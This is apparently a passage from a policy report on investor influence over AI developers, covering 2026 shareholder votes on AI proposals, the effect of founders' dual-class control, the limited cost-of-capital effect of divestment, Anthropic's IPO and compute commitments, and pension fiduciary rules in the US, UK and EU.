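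Some shareholders are trying to keep their right to file proposals through agreements with companies. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, filed proposals asking Procter & Gamble, Microsoft and Oracle to preserve shareholders' access to the ballot. Microsoft settled and will keep these rights in place through 2027 even if the federal rule is eliminated, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026).

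### The results

No AI proposal at a US company won a majority in 2026. Zepralka and colleagues counted 20 such proposals, up from 18 in 2025 and 12 in 2024. Support ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%.

Most AI proposals go to Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Average support for these proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The table shows ten results from 2026.

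| Request | Sponsor | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how AI data centres affect climate targets | Various | 18.4% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Report on the risks of misusing outside data to train AI | Conservative (NLPC) | – | 12.3% | 10.2% |
| Action on AI-generated misinformation | Left-leaning | – | 9.3% | – |
| Action on surveillance and censorship | Left-leaning | – | 6% | – |
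| Formal audit committee oversight of AI | Left-leaning | – | 3.7% | – |
| Report on water use | Conservative (Inspire Investing) | – | 1.5% | – |
| An AI advisory council focused on workers | Unclear | 0.001% | – | – |

These ten results average 7.6%, so they are probably the ones behind Glass Lewis' figure. The 0.001% for the workers' council proposal seems to result from how it was introduced. Westcott mentions that one proposal at Amazon came from the floor of the meeting, which normally means it was not on the proxy card. If this was the workers' council proposal, most shareholders never had a chance to support it. The other nine results average 8.4%.

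Support hardly changed for proposals that shareholders filed a second time. The climate proposal at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%, while the one on training data went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. The drop in average support between 2025 and 2026 therefore seems to come mostly from a change in the mix of proposals, but this doesn't explain the much larger drop the year before.

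None of the ten proposals focused on catastrophic misuse or loss of human control, so the votes on them are poor evidence of how shareholders would vote on, say, outside testing for biological weapons risks.

### Removing the founders' votes

The official results at Meta and Alphabet include the founders' votes. Both companies have *dual-class shares*, in which some shares carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls 60.8% of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's founders control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet. In each case the founders own less than a fifth of the company.

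If we assume that the founders voted all their shares against a proposal, the support among everyone else was

st / (t − f)

Here s is the official support, t is the turnout (the share of all possible votes that shareholders cast) and f is the founders' share of all possible votes.

In 2026 a proposal to give every Meta share one vote received 26.5% of the votes cast. Zuckerberg held 60.8% of all possible votes, and the estimates here assume he cast them all against the proposal. At full turnout, 68% of other shareholders' votes were in favour (26.5/39.2). At 92% turnout, the proposal received 24.4% of all possible votes and other shareholders cast 31.2%, so 78% of their votes were in favour. Lower turnout raises the figure because the missing votes all belong to other shareholders.

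The proposal on AI training data received 10.2% at Meta. The same calculation gives 26% at full turnout and 30% at 92% turnout.

| Proposal | Official support | Others in favour, full turnout | Others in favour, 92% turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: one share, one vote | 26.5% | 68% | 78% |
| Meta: AI training data | 10.2% | 26% | 30% |
| Meta: data centres and climate | 6.9% | 18% | 20% |
| Alphabet: one share, one vote | 31.2% | 66% | 73% |
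| Alphabet: AI training data | 12.3% | 26% | 29% |
| Alphabet: data centres and climate | 7.4% | 16% | 17% |
| Alphabet: audit committee oversight of AI | 3.7% | 8% | 9% |

The founders' votes decided the result on voting rights but not on AI. If each share had carried one vote and Zuckerberg had owned as much as 20% of Meta, the voting rights proposal would have received about 54% of the votes and the training data proposal only about 21%.

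A founder's votes can also keep a proposal from returning. The training data proposal at Meta fell short of the 15% it needed on its second vote, so Meta could exclude it in 2027. If Zuckerberg votes against the proposal, it needs at least 38% of the other votes to reach 15%. The climate proposal at Amazon got more than 15% and can return.

Shareholders have asked companies with dual-class shares to publish vote results separately for each class, which would make much of this guesswork unnecessary. These proposals averaged 17.3% support in 2026. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require companies to publish the separate results.

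### Why support is low

The founders' votes explain most of the difference in support between companies. The climate proposal received 18.4% at Amazon, which has no controlling shareholder, and about 16% to 20% of the votes of shareholders other than the founders at Alphabet and Meta. But the founders already controlled both companies in 2024, so their votes don't explain why average support has fallen since then.

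Politics probably explains part of the fall. ISS backed 43% of environmental and social proposals in 2024 but only 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026, according to Westcott. In February 2025, the SEC issued guidance that discourages large investors from pressing management too hard, and Zepralka and colleagues think it may have affected votes as well as private talks. Average support for AI proposals fell by more than half in 2025, when both changes took effect. But ISS may also have found the later proposals less convincing, so the effects of politics and proposal quality are hard to separate.

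The sponsor's politics seem to matter less than what the proposal asks for. Proposals on social matters from groups opposed to environmental and social investing averaged 2% support at technology companies, according to Cooley. But the NLPC's training data proposal won about a quarter of the votes that the founders didn't control. It asked for a report on a risk that also worries people on the left, and ISS endorsed it.

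Votes also depend on how much a proposal would restrict the board. A proposal at Alphabet would have made one particular committee responsible for AI oversight, and even among the other shareholders only about 8% or 9% of votes supported it. Glass Lewis suggests that investors trust boards to organise their own oversight unless the sponsor shows a clear problem, and that some worried about overloading the audit committee. A shareholder who wanted stronger oversight of AI could easily have voted against this proposal.

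The same investors do not always trust the board, since they voted by a clear majority to take away the founders' extra votes. They seem more willing to overrule a company on shareholders' rights, which they know well, than on AI. In June 2026, shareholders of the Canadian software company Shopify rejected a responsible AI proposal that the board had called a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan, 2026, in *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*). A proposal's sponsor can answer this objection in advance by pointing to a specific incident or a failed test.

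### What a losing vote can achieve

Shareholder proposals are usually only advisory even when they win, but a losing proposal can still get results. Alphabet published a supplement to its proxy statement describing its water commitments, although only 1.5% of votes supported the proposal on water use.

Many sponsors get what they want before the vote. Sponsors withdrew about a quarter of environmental and social proposals in 2026, often because the company had agreed to do something. Inspire Investing approached 38 companies and withdrew or never filed nearly two dozen proposals after successful talks. A company has more reason to negotiate if it expects the proposal to do well, so a proposal that loses with a fair amount of support can help its sponsor negotiate the next year.

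The best evidence that shareholder proposals can bring lasting change comes from corporate governance. McRitchie points to *proxy access*, which lets large shareholders nominate directors on the company's ballot. It spread from 6 companies to about 800 after a campaign of shareholder proposals. But many of those proposals won majorities, and the reform cost companies little. Nobody appears to have shown that an AI proposal changed how a frontier developer tests or releases its models.

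### Votes against directors

Shareholders can also vote against the directors who oversee AI. They don't need Rule 14a-8 for this, so they could still do it if the SEC abolished the rule. In 2026 directors of technology companies received 94.3% support on average, so even 20% opposition would attract attention.

Campaigns over AI have not come near that level. After Amazon excluded the proposal on responsible AI and six others, the SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged shareholders to vote against members of the committee responsible. ISS supported the directors, and they received 90% to 94% of the vote. Majority Action opposed directors at four electricity companies that it accused of weakening their climate commitments, partly to power data centres. Those directors received 89% to 98% of the vote.

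Investors do vote against directors when a company restricts shareholders' own rights. At Service Corporation International, 57% of votes went against the chair of the governance committee after the company limited shareholders' ability to sue. A director who loses such a vote may still stay, because many companies only require the director to offer to resign, and the board can refuse. Proposals to make defeated directors leave within nine months averaged 14.8% support in 2026.

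Hedge funds have had more success pushing companies to use more AI. Starboard Value urged the travel company TripAdvisor to adopt AI faster to cut costs, and gained four of the ten board seats in a settlement. Irenic Capital Management made a similar demand of Snap, which said in April that it was cutting 16% of its full-time jobs and would use AI more. These funds were promising shareholders higher profits and could threaten a fight for control of the board. Sponsors of AI safety proposals rarely have either advantage.

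### Proposals for 2027

On 30 November 2026 the SOC Investment Group announced proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The proposals ask each company to report how much revenue its AI products earn and how much they would need to earn to justify its spending on data centres, according to the group's *Artificial Intelligence*.

This request may win more support than most earlier ones because it concerns returns and leaves the board free to run the business. However, it is only loosely related to the harm AI can do to others. Publishing the figures might discourage reckless spending, but it might also pressure executives to show more revenue, for example by releasing new models sooner.

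## Refusing or withdrawing money

Investors who can't change an AI company by talking or voting can still sell their shares, which is called *divestment*, or decline to buy new ones. Selling existing shares takes no money from the company, but a start-up that a venture fund turns down has to find the money elsewhere or do without it.

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a private sale alongside it, according to Zinner. Its shares closed at $88.91 the next day, but Anthropic received nothing from that day's trading, which was between investors.

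### How a refusal could change a company

Selling shares can change a company's conduct by pushing down its share price. The company then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. The return investors require for funding a company is its *cost of capital*, and if this rises, some of the company's projects are no longer profitable enough to pursue. Executives and staff who own shares also lose wealth when the price falls, which gives them a more personal reason to care.

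A public refusal can also hurt a company's reputation with customers, recruits and lawmakers. The damage depends more on who refuses and how widely they publicize it than on how much money they control.

Refusing to supply new money matters most when the company needs it by a certain date and nobody else can provide it in time. SoftBank used this kind of power in 2025 when it made part of its investment in OpenAI conditional on a restructuring, though it was not asking OpenAI to be more cautious.

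### The effect on the cost of capital

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate how far divestment raises the cost of capital. When some investors refuse to own a group of companies, the others have to hold more of them than they otherwise would. They want a slightly higher return for this, so the price has to fall. If the targeted companies are about as volatile as the whole market, the rise is roughly

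Δr ≈ P × f × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

Here Δr is the rise in the targeted companies' cost of capital, and P is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets. The targeted companies' share of the stock market is f, and γ is the share of investors' wealth held by those who refuse to own those companies. The correlation ρ measures how closely the targeted companies' returns follow those of the rest of the market. If the two move almost together, ρ is close to 1 and investors need very little extra return to swap one for the other.

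Berk and van Binsbergen put γ at less than 2% in the United States and f at about a quarter, and find that ρ is very high. They estimate that divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point). The formula gives the same result if P is 6% and ρ is 0.925. They also say socially responsible investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. With the same P and ρ, these investors would need about 82% of the market to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

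Suppose that investors with 5% of all wealth in shares sell their shares in an AI developer that makes up 2% of the market. If ρ is 0.6 and P is 6%, the developer's cost of capital rises by 6% × 0.02 × (0.05/0.95) × (1 − 0.36), or about 0.4 basis points. The table compares this with divestment from seven large AI-related companies that, by Caldecott's calculation, make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index. The figures for γ and ρ in the AI examples are invented.

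| Case | f | γ | ρ | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate | 25% | 2% | 0.925 | 0.44 basis points |
| One AI developer | 2% | 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 basis points |
| Seven large AI companies | 20% | 5% | 0.8 | 2.3 basis points |
| The same seven, with mass divestment | 20% | 70% | 0.8 | 101 basis points |

A single AI developer is probably much more volatile than the market. If its returns are twice as volatile, their variance is four times as large, and the return investors require rises by about 1.6 basis points instead of 0.4. A developer that raised $100 billion would then have to earn an extra $16 million a year for its investors, which is far too little to make it delay a model.

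Share prices seem to support the theory. Berk and van Binsbergen found that joining or leaving the index behind Vanguard's FTSE Social Index Fund, the world's largest social index fund, had little effect on a company's share price. However, economists still disagree about how much sustainable investing as a whole has changed companies' cost of capital. The formula assumes a market full of willing buyers, so it fits Alphabet better than a private developer that can approach only a few dozen investors.

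A higher cost of capital could even make a company less careful. If money is expensive, quick sales become more attractive than safety research that pays off years later.

Berk and van Binsbergen expect refusing new money to achieve little if the project is profitable, because other investors will usually fund it. (Excuse rights in private funds have the same weakness.) They think investors achieve more by paying for useful projects that would otherwise lose money, or by buying shares and voting them. In AI, an investor could fund outside tests or better security that a developer wouldn't pay for itself.

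### Selling compared with voting

A shareholder who sells also gives up the vote, usually to someone who cares less about the problem. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling with voting in a mathematical model. Voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about other people, while selling does so only if everybody cares a great deal. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither generally gives the best outcome.

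The result depends on how little a diversified shareholder has to give up. The earlier safety measure costs a developer $10 billion and saves the economy $200 billion, a net gain of $190 billion. An investor who owns a millionth of the developer loses $10,000 if the measure passes. If this investor values each dollar of benefit to society at only a millionth of a dollar, the measure is still worth $190,000 to them, so they vote for it.

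Selling the same shares does far less. Even if the sale raised the chance that the company adopts the measure by one millionth, the expected gain to society would be $190,000, which this investor values at 19 cents, probably less than the trading fee. Broccardo and colleagues add that people's reasons for joining a divestment campaign don't match the interests of society, so divestment can lead to a worse outcome than if everyone were selfish.

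The model assumes that investors vote as if their own vote will decide the matter, that they know how much harm the company does, and that the company does what the majority wants. The last assumption is often false for AI companies, because shareholder votes are usually only advisory and founders are often in control. At Anthropic, the outcome depends on whether the founders care about the harm, no matter how public-spirited the other shareholders are.

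Investors also disagree about what counts as harm. A growth-first investor who cares about other people might vote against delaying a model. The median support of about 10% for AI proposals in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that most investors are selfish. Many may have thought the proposals would do no good, and asset managers cast many of the votes on behalf of people they never consulted.

Voting is still usually a better choice than selling at Microsoft or Amazon, where no founder controls the result. At a company with a controlling founder, shares carry very little power, so an investor gives up less by selling them. Under the formula, though, the sale probably won't achieve much either.

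### Whether the need for money gives investors power

Frontier developers need so much money that investors could in principle stop them by collectively refusing to fund them. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments in early November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The company estimated that this total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion of computing payments. A week later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports.

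Only $70.7 billion of these commitments was due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and Anthropic expected the total due to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. It may also be able to avoid some of the payments, because $213.8 billion, or about 24% of the original total, was subject to contractual conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

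The $117 billion from the listing would cover about 20 months of payments at the first year's rate, even without any sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year, though this also has to cover staff and other costs. Anthropic could therefore probably get through 2027 without raising more money from investors. After that, the listed commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, so it will need much higher revenue, new investors or lenders, or smaller commitments.

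Investors' best recent chance to make demands of Anthropic was just before its listing, but there were plenty of buyers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026) reported a week beforehand that investors had ordered about six times the shares on offer. If all those orders were genuine, investors could have withdrawn five-sixths of them and Anthropic would still have sold every share.

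The orders for shares probably weren't all genuine. Kedrosky (2026) explains in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth* that institutions routinely ask for more shares than they want because they expect to get only a fraction of their request. Kedrosky once bid for all of Facebook's offering. If true demand was only 1.5 times the supply, a refusal by a third of the buyers would have eliminated the excess demand.

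The share sale and early trading are better evidence of demand than the order book. Anthropic sought up to $64.4 billion but raised $81.3 billion, and its shares opened 34% above the offer price, as CBS News reported. They lost most of that gain by the end of the following day, so unmet demand may have been limited, but a few cautious pension funds could not have left the offering short of buyers.

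Some of the large buyers of Anthropic's shares also supplied it with chips or computing. Nvidia planned to buy about $10 billion of shares, according to The Straits Times, and Google and Broadcom also bought some. These companies sell more if Anthropic grows faster, so they have good reason to invest without asking it to slow down. A pension fund that made its money conditional on a slower pace would have been competing with them.

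While investors are eager, developers who need money will mostly take it from those who demand the least. This could change if investors become less eager, as OpenAI's lower valuation in late 2026 suggests. But investors worried about their returns may well ask for faster sales, and a developer with tens of billions of dollars in bills would have a strong reason to agree. A shortage of money might slow AI development by reducing the number of chips a company can use, but it might also lead the company to cut its safety team first.

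### Funds that have refused

It is hard to find a fund that has publicly sold or excluded an AI developer because of catastrophic risk. In the clearest related case, which concerned misuse, the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold about $24 million of shares in Palantir, a US data analysis company, in October 2024 over concerns that its AI-based surveillance products contributed to human rights abuses in the occupied Palestinian territories. Palantir's share price roughly quadrupled over the next year, so the sale clearly didn't cut off its access to capital.

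One reason for the lack of cases may be that few funds have the written beliefs about AI that Caldecott recommends, so they have no agreed basis for ruling a company out.

Some pension funds have asked for changes without threatening to withhold investment. In May 2026 the heads of public pension funds in New York City, New York State and California, which together had more than $1 trillion, objected to SpaceX's planned governance in a joint letter (NYC Comptroller, 2026). They were concerned about shareholders' rights rather than AI risk. SpaceX went public the next month with Musk still in control.

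In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to pause its listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine oversees pension funds that hold $330 billion for more than 750,000 people, and he warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly hurt the share price, as 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) reported.

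The city had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic through private markets, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. This is about 0.003% of the city's pension assets and a tiny sum for Anthropic. Yet the company contacted Levine within days of the letter (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026)). It was probably more worried about publicity and other pension funds joining in than about losing the city's money.

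In the same week, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, employee-level access to assess the models' risks. Levine's letter may have affected the timing but is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Anthropic's chief executive had already proposed outside auditors in September. Levine repeated the warning on 2 November and added concerns about weak shareholder rights, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). The SOC Investment Group also urged caution, and critics organised a petition and a protest (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*). Anthropic still listed on 19 November.

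Sustainable funds are under a different kind of pressure because many already own shares in large technology companies. Ellmen (2026) explains in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* that these funds bought technology shares from the early 2000s because the companies paid well and seemed to cause little environmental damage. Data centres have since increased the companies' emissions, and the public has become more hostile. In one US poll, the share of respondents who opposed a data centre in their own community rose from 42% in August 2025 to 75% a year later.

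Selling shares in these companies would be a large financial bet. Suppose the seven AI companies make up a fifth of an index and return 25% in a year while the rest of the index returns 5%. The index returns 9%, so a fund that excludes the seven falls four percentage points behind. If the seven lose 35% instead, the index loses 3% and the same fund finishes eight points ahead. A manager whose clients compare it with the index every quarter may be unwilling to take that risk, even if it shares their concerns about AI.

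### Investing in order to influence

Some investors worried about AI risk have funded AI companies rather than divesting from them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* notes, and before that in DeepMind, now part of Google. Tallinn has described the DeepMind investment as a way to get close to the people building AI and talk to them about safety. He has also argued that money from investors who care about safety can displace money from those who don't.

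DeepMind shows how temporary such influence can be. Google bought the company in 2014 and reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board, but never published a list of its members. The sale ended the early investors' rights as shareholders. The founders could still hold views that Tallinn had persuaded them to adopt, but he no longer had a stake he could use to press them.

In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Two years later he said the company paid more attention to safety than its rivals, but he doubted whether it or anyone else should be building such dangerous technology.

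Critics of this strategy argue that the money speeds up the AI race. Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind, saying he wanted to keep an eye on AI. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, partly because he feared that Google would dominate the field, and former OpenAI employees who wanted a safer approach later founded Anthropic. Concern about AI risk therefore helped create two more frontier developers, each of which increased the pressure on the others to move quickly.

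The strength of this objection depends on whether someone else would have supplied the money. If other investors would have funded the full $124 million, Tallinn's investment gave Anthropic no extra money but replaced another investor with a safety-minded one. If nobody else was willing, Tallinn had much more bargaining power, but his money also brought a new competitor to the frontier sooner. An investor who wants influence without acceleration should therefore look for a popular early round and ask for a board seat, though a popular company has less reason to grant one.

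Supporters of the strategy can reply that a careful company at the frontier can influence its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for an industry-wide slowdown of frontier development, according to Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). Altman and Musk both backed his proposal for outside auditors. Rival leaders would probably have paid less attention to someone without a frontier model. But Anthropic has not yet slowed down on its own, and it would be hard to show that any investor caused Amodei to take these positions.

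Investors can also avoid speeding up a developer by buying its shares from existing shareholders. In 2024 the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation paid $7.5 million for 250,000 Anthropic shares because they thought its mission matched their own. The shares came from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so Anthropic received none of the money. Ellmen cites a report that the share price has since risen 50-fold, which would make the stake worth about $375 million.

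There is no public evidence that the three investors have changed anything at Anthropic, and their stake is too small to give them many votes. If they sold, the gain could pay for a great deal of independent safety research. While they hold the shares, they have a financial reason to believe that Anthropic is the responsible choice.

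## What regulators require of pension funds and fund managers

A pension fund puts its members' money at stake when it refuses to buy an AI company's shares or pays staff to press the company for safety tests. Its trustees and the managers they hire must be able to legally justify such decisions. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, they may generally act on an AI risk that threatens the fund's returns. The rules differ on how much evidence they need, whether harm to the wider economy counts, and how closely they may cooperate with other investors.

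| Investor | Supervisor | Main duty | Attention to AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US private-sector pension plans | Labor Department | Prudence, and loyalty to members' financial benefits | Permitted if it bears on risk or return; a proposed rule may discourage it |
| US state and local pension funds | State officials and courts | Varies by state | Florida restricts it; Illinois requires a sustainability policy that could cover it |
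| UK pension trustees | The Pensions Regulator | Members' best interests | Required if financially material |
| EU pension funds | National supervisors | Members' best long-term interests | Permitted, and required where AI creates social or governance risks to the portfolio |
| US managers | SEC | The client's best interest | Permitted if it serves the client |
| UK managers | Financial Conduct Authority | The client's best interests | Permitted |
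| EU managers | National supervisors | The interests of the fund and its investors | Required where AI is a material sustainability risk |

None of these duties mentions AI by name. Each investor has to decide whether AI risk falls under a general term such as "risk and return".

### US workplace pensions

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs the pension plans of private employers, including 401(k) plans, in which workers usually choose from a menu of funds. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on the Exercise of Shareholder Rights* (2026) explains that the people who choose and manage a plan's investments must act prudently and solely to provide benefits and pay reasonable expenses. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that "benefits" here means financial benefits. Anyone who breaks these duties may have to repay the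 plan's losses personally.

Since 1988 the Labor Department has treated voting as part of managing a plan's shares, but it has often changed its advice on how to use shareholder rights. In 1994 it accepted efforts to influence a company if they were likely to add more to the value of the plan's investment than they cost. In 2008 it told plans to consider only factors related to that value. It withdrew the 2008 guidance in 2016 because the guidance had discouraged plans from voting. In 2018 it suggested that a plan spending money to change a company's policy might need to document how the cost compared with the expected gain. Nobody could make that comparison with much confidence for a policy meant to reduce catastrophic AI risk.

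A 2020 rule let pension plans skip many shareholder votes, but a 2022 rule removed those exemptions. The 2022 rule also lets plans weigh the economic effects of climate change and other environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. A federal judge upheld it in February 2025, and it is still in force.

On 23 November 2026 the Department of Labor proposed changing its ESG rule again. According to *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026), the proposal would remove the reference to ESG factors and the tiebreaker, which lets a plan choose between financially equal funds based on other benefits. The public has 60 days to comment, so the department is unlikely to finish the rule before February 2027.

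If two funds have the same expected risk and return but one excludes AI developers that refuse outside safety tests, the 2022 rule lets a plan pick that fund because it is better for society, and the proposal would forbid this. Exact ties are rare, though, and only about 5% of 401(k) plans offered an ESG fund in 2025. The proposal may matter more for AI because it would apply the same standard of loyalty to voting and engagement. A plan could still vote for safety tests to protect its returns, but its fiduciaries would want a written record of that reason.

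Courts can enforce the duty of loyalty without a new rule. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas found that American Airlines had breached that duty to members of its 401(k) plans by letting BlackRock use the plans' shares to pursue environmental and social aims. The judge later found no proof that the plans had lost money and awarded no damages. Even so, the ruling may lead employers to prefer managers who say little about AI risk.

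More workers may soon own part of a private AI company through their pension. The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (March 2026) proposed legal protection for 401(k) plans that follow a set process when choosing investments, including funds that hold alternative assets such as private equity.

### State and local pension funds

ERISA does not cover the pension funds of state and local governments, such as CalPERS. Each state sets their duties, usually in words similar to ERISA's, but some states have added opposing rules. Florida's 2023 law limits investment decisions and votes to "pecuniary" factors, which are those expected to materially affect risk or return, and rules out social, political and ideological aims. Illinois has required public funds to adopt a sustainable investment policy since 2020.

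A Florida fund could still vote for outside tests of a developer's models if it expected an accident to cause large losses for shareholders, but it would struggle to justify a vote meant to protect jobs at other companies. Funds in some other states have started asking companies about jobs. In 2025 CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' fund, questioned executives at 18 companies about AI's effects on their workforce, according to *AI Stewardship in Motion*.

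Several states, including Texas and Oklahoma, have also passed laws against financial firms that they accuse of boycotting oil and gas companies. These laws can conflict with a pension fund's duty to its members. In 2024 an Oklahoma trial judge blocked that state's law after a retired public employee argued that it made the pension fund serve a political purpose at members' expense.

### UK trustees

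UK trustees must invest in their members' best interests. Regulations require most schemes to publish a policy on financially material factors, including ESG factors, and on voting and engagement. The Pensions Regulator's *Why managing systemic risk is core to trusteeship* states that trustees have a duty to understand and manage financially material systemic risks, so a board that considers AI such a risk can't ignore it.

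Many boards may never examine the question. UKSIF, a British association for sustainable finance, lists legal uncertainty among the obstacles to considering systemic risks, along with trustees' limited understanding and capacity. This uncertainty dates back at least to the Kay Review of UK equity markets, which found that some firms in the investment chain interpreted their duty as maximising short-term returns (Department for Work and Pensions, 2015).

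The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, said in 2014 that trustees should take account of anything financially material. They may also act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think members share it and the decision does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. Trustees could exclude a maker of AI weapons under this test, for example, but they would need some evidence of what members think.

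Campaigners wanted Parliament to go further. mallowstreet's *Statutory guidance set to clarify fiduciary duty* describes an amendment, backed by 34 MPs, that would have let trustees consider system-level effects, foreseeable effects on living standards, and members' views. The government offered statutory guidance instead, but the law firm CMS reports that the House of Lords defeated the clause that would have allowed it. The Pension Schemes Act 2026 therefore does not address whether trustees may consider these factors.

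A working group led by the judge Sir Robin Knowles drafted guidance, and the government opened a consultation on it in November 2026. Knowles had already led a group whose paper, the Financial Markets Law Committee's *Pension Fund Trustees and Fiduciary Duties* (2024), examined trustees' duties on climate change.

Conway reports in *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation* that the government's draft guidance on trustees' fiduciary duty encourages them to consider long-term and systemic risks, even if these are uncertain or hard to quantify. The draft lists "technological developments" as an example of what may be financially material. Trustees worried about an AI catastrophe could therefore act on a reasoned judgement without first calculating how much a safety measure would save the fund.

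The draft also lets trustees consider members' future living costs if there is a credible financial connection. If attackers used AI to disrupt food or energy supplies, prices might rise and members' pensions would buy less, even if the fund's own investments kept their value.

Trustees who follow the guidance will get no special protection if someone sues them. The pensions minister, Torsten Bell, confirmed in the UK Parliament's *Pension Funds* (2026) that the guidance creates no new duties, protections or liabilities.

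### EU pension funds

The EU's pension directive, IORP II, requires workplace pension funds to invest in the best long-term interests of members and beneficiaries as a whole. Member states must allow these funds to consider the long-term effects of their investments on environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. A fund's risk management must also cover ESG risks to its portfolio, which could include social risks such as discrimination by an AI system and governance risks such as a board's failure to supervise AI.

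The directive does not require a fund to avoid a risky company or vote in a particular way. National supervisors enforce it, so a Dutch fund and an Italian fund may be asked different questions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the directive, mainly to make workplace pensions larger and more efficient.

### Whose losses count as financial

Few people argue that trustees may give up part of members' pensions for the general good. It is harder to say whether they may accept a loss on one company to protect the rest of the portfolio.

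The safety measure in the earlier example would cost a pension fund $1 million through its shares in the AI developer and save it $2 million elsewhere. Trustees should oppose the measure if they look at each company separately, but support it if they look at the whole portfolio, because the fund gains $1 million overall. Supporters can point out that ERISA's rules already require plans to judge an investment as part of their portfolio, and that members' pensions depend on the total.

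The fund gets that $1 million gain only if the developer adopts the measure. If the fund's engagement makes adoption 5 percentage points more likely, the expected gain is $50,000. Spending $30,000 on engagement would be in members' interests, but spending $100,000 would not. A cautious lawyer would also ask how the fund estimated the 5 points. Sharing the work with other funds would lower the cost but bring other legal risks.

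Critics of the portfolio view fear that it has no limit, since almost any social problem affects the economy somehow. Trustees could use it to justify causes that matter more to them than to members. It also requires trustees to judge whole industries, which they may be badly qualified to do. These are good reasons to demand evidence of a financial connection and a sensible budget, but weaker reasons to ignore a risk that could hurt most of the fund's investments at once.

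The portfolio view seems closest to what the UK draft guidance describes. US pension law doesn't clearly forbid it, but a plan that relied on it would take more legal risk. Neither country's law would let trustees count every harm to strangers as a loss to the fund.

*AI Stewardship in Motion* attributes European and British investors' lead on AI partly to their broader view of fiduciary duty. The law is probably not the whole explanation, because the largest US public pension funds are exempt from ERISA, and many of them could do more under their own states' laws than they have so far.

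### Fund and asset managers in the United States

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which the SEC enforces, requires managers to treat clients with care and loyalty. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that a private fund manager's client is the fund, not each limited partner. A separate rule forbids managers from misleading investors in the fund, so a firm could face a penalty if it falsely told its limited partners that it checked the safety of every AI company it invested in. Firms that advise only venture funds do not have to register with the SEC and have fewer compliance duties.

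A registered manager that votes clients' shares must have a written voting policy, describe it to clients and tell them how to get its voting record. Mutual funds publish their votes once a year. Managers don't generally have to report what they told a company in private or what changed as a result. A client may therefore see a vote against an AI proposal without learning that the manager had raised the same concern with the board.

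In August 2023 the SEC adopted rules to give investors in private funds more information. Registered managers would have had to send quarterly statements of fees and performance, and all private fund managers would have had to disclose preferential terms given to other investors. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down all the rules, holding that Congress had not given the SEC the power to make them.

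Those rules did not mention AI, but they would have helped LPs who wanted to ask about it. If one LP had won a side letter on AI incidents, the others would have learned of it and could have asked for the same terms. LPs now depend on their contracts to find out about such side letters.

The US pension law ERISA also gives venture managers a way to ask about AI. A fund that takes a lot of ERISA money can avoid the law's strict rules for managers by qualifying as a *venture capital operating company*. To qualify, it must normally hold at least half of its assets, measured by cost, in companies where it has a contractual right to influence management. This is why funds often get a management rights letter, which entitles them to consult a start-up's executives. A manager can use these consultations to ask about safety tests.

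### Managers in the EU and the UK

EU rules require private fund managers to act in the best interests of their funds and investors. Since 2022 larger managers have also had to take account of *sustainability risks*, meaning environmental, social or governance events that could materially reduce an investment's value. Many venture managers are small enough to face lighter rules.

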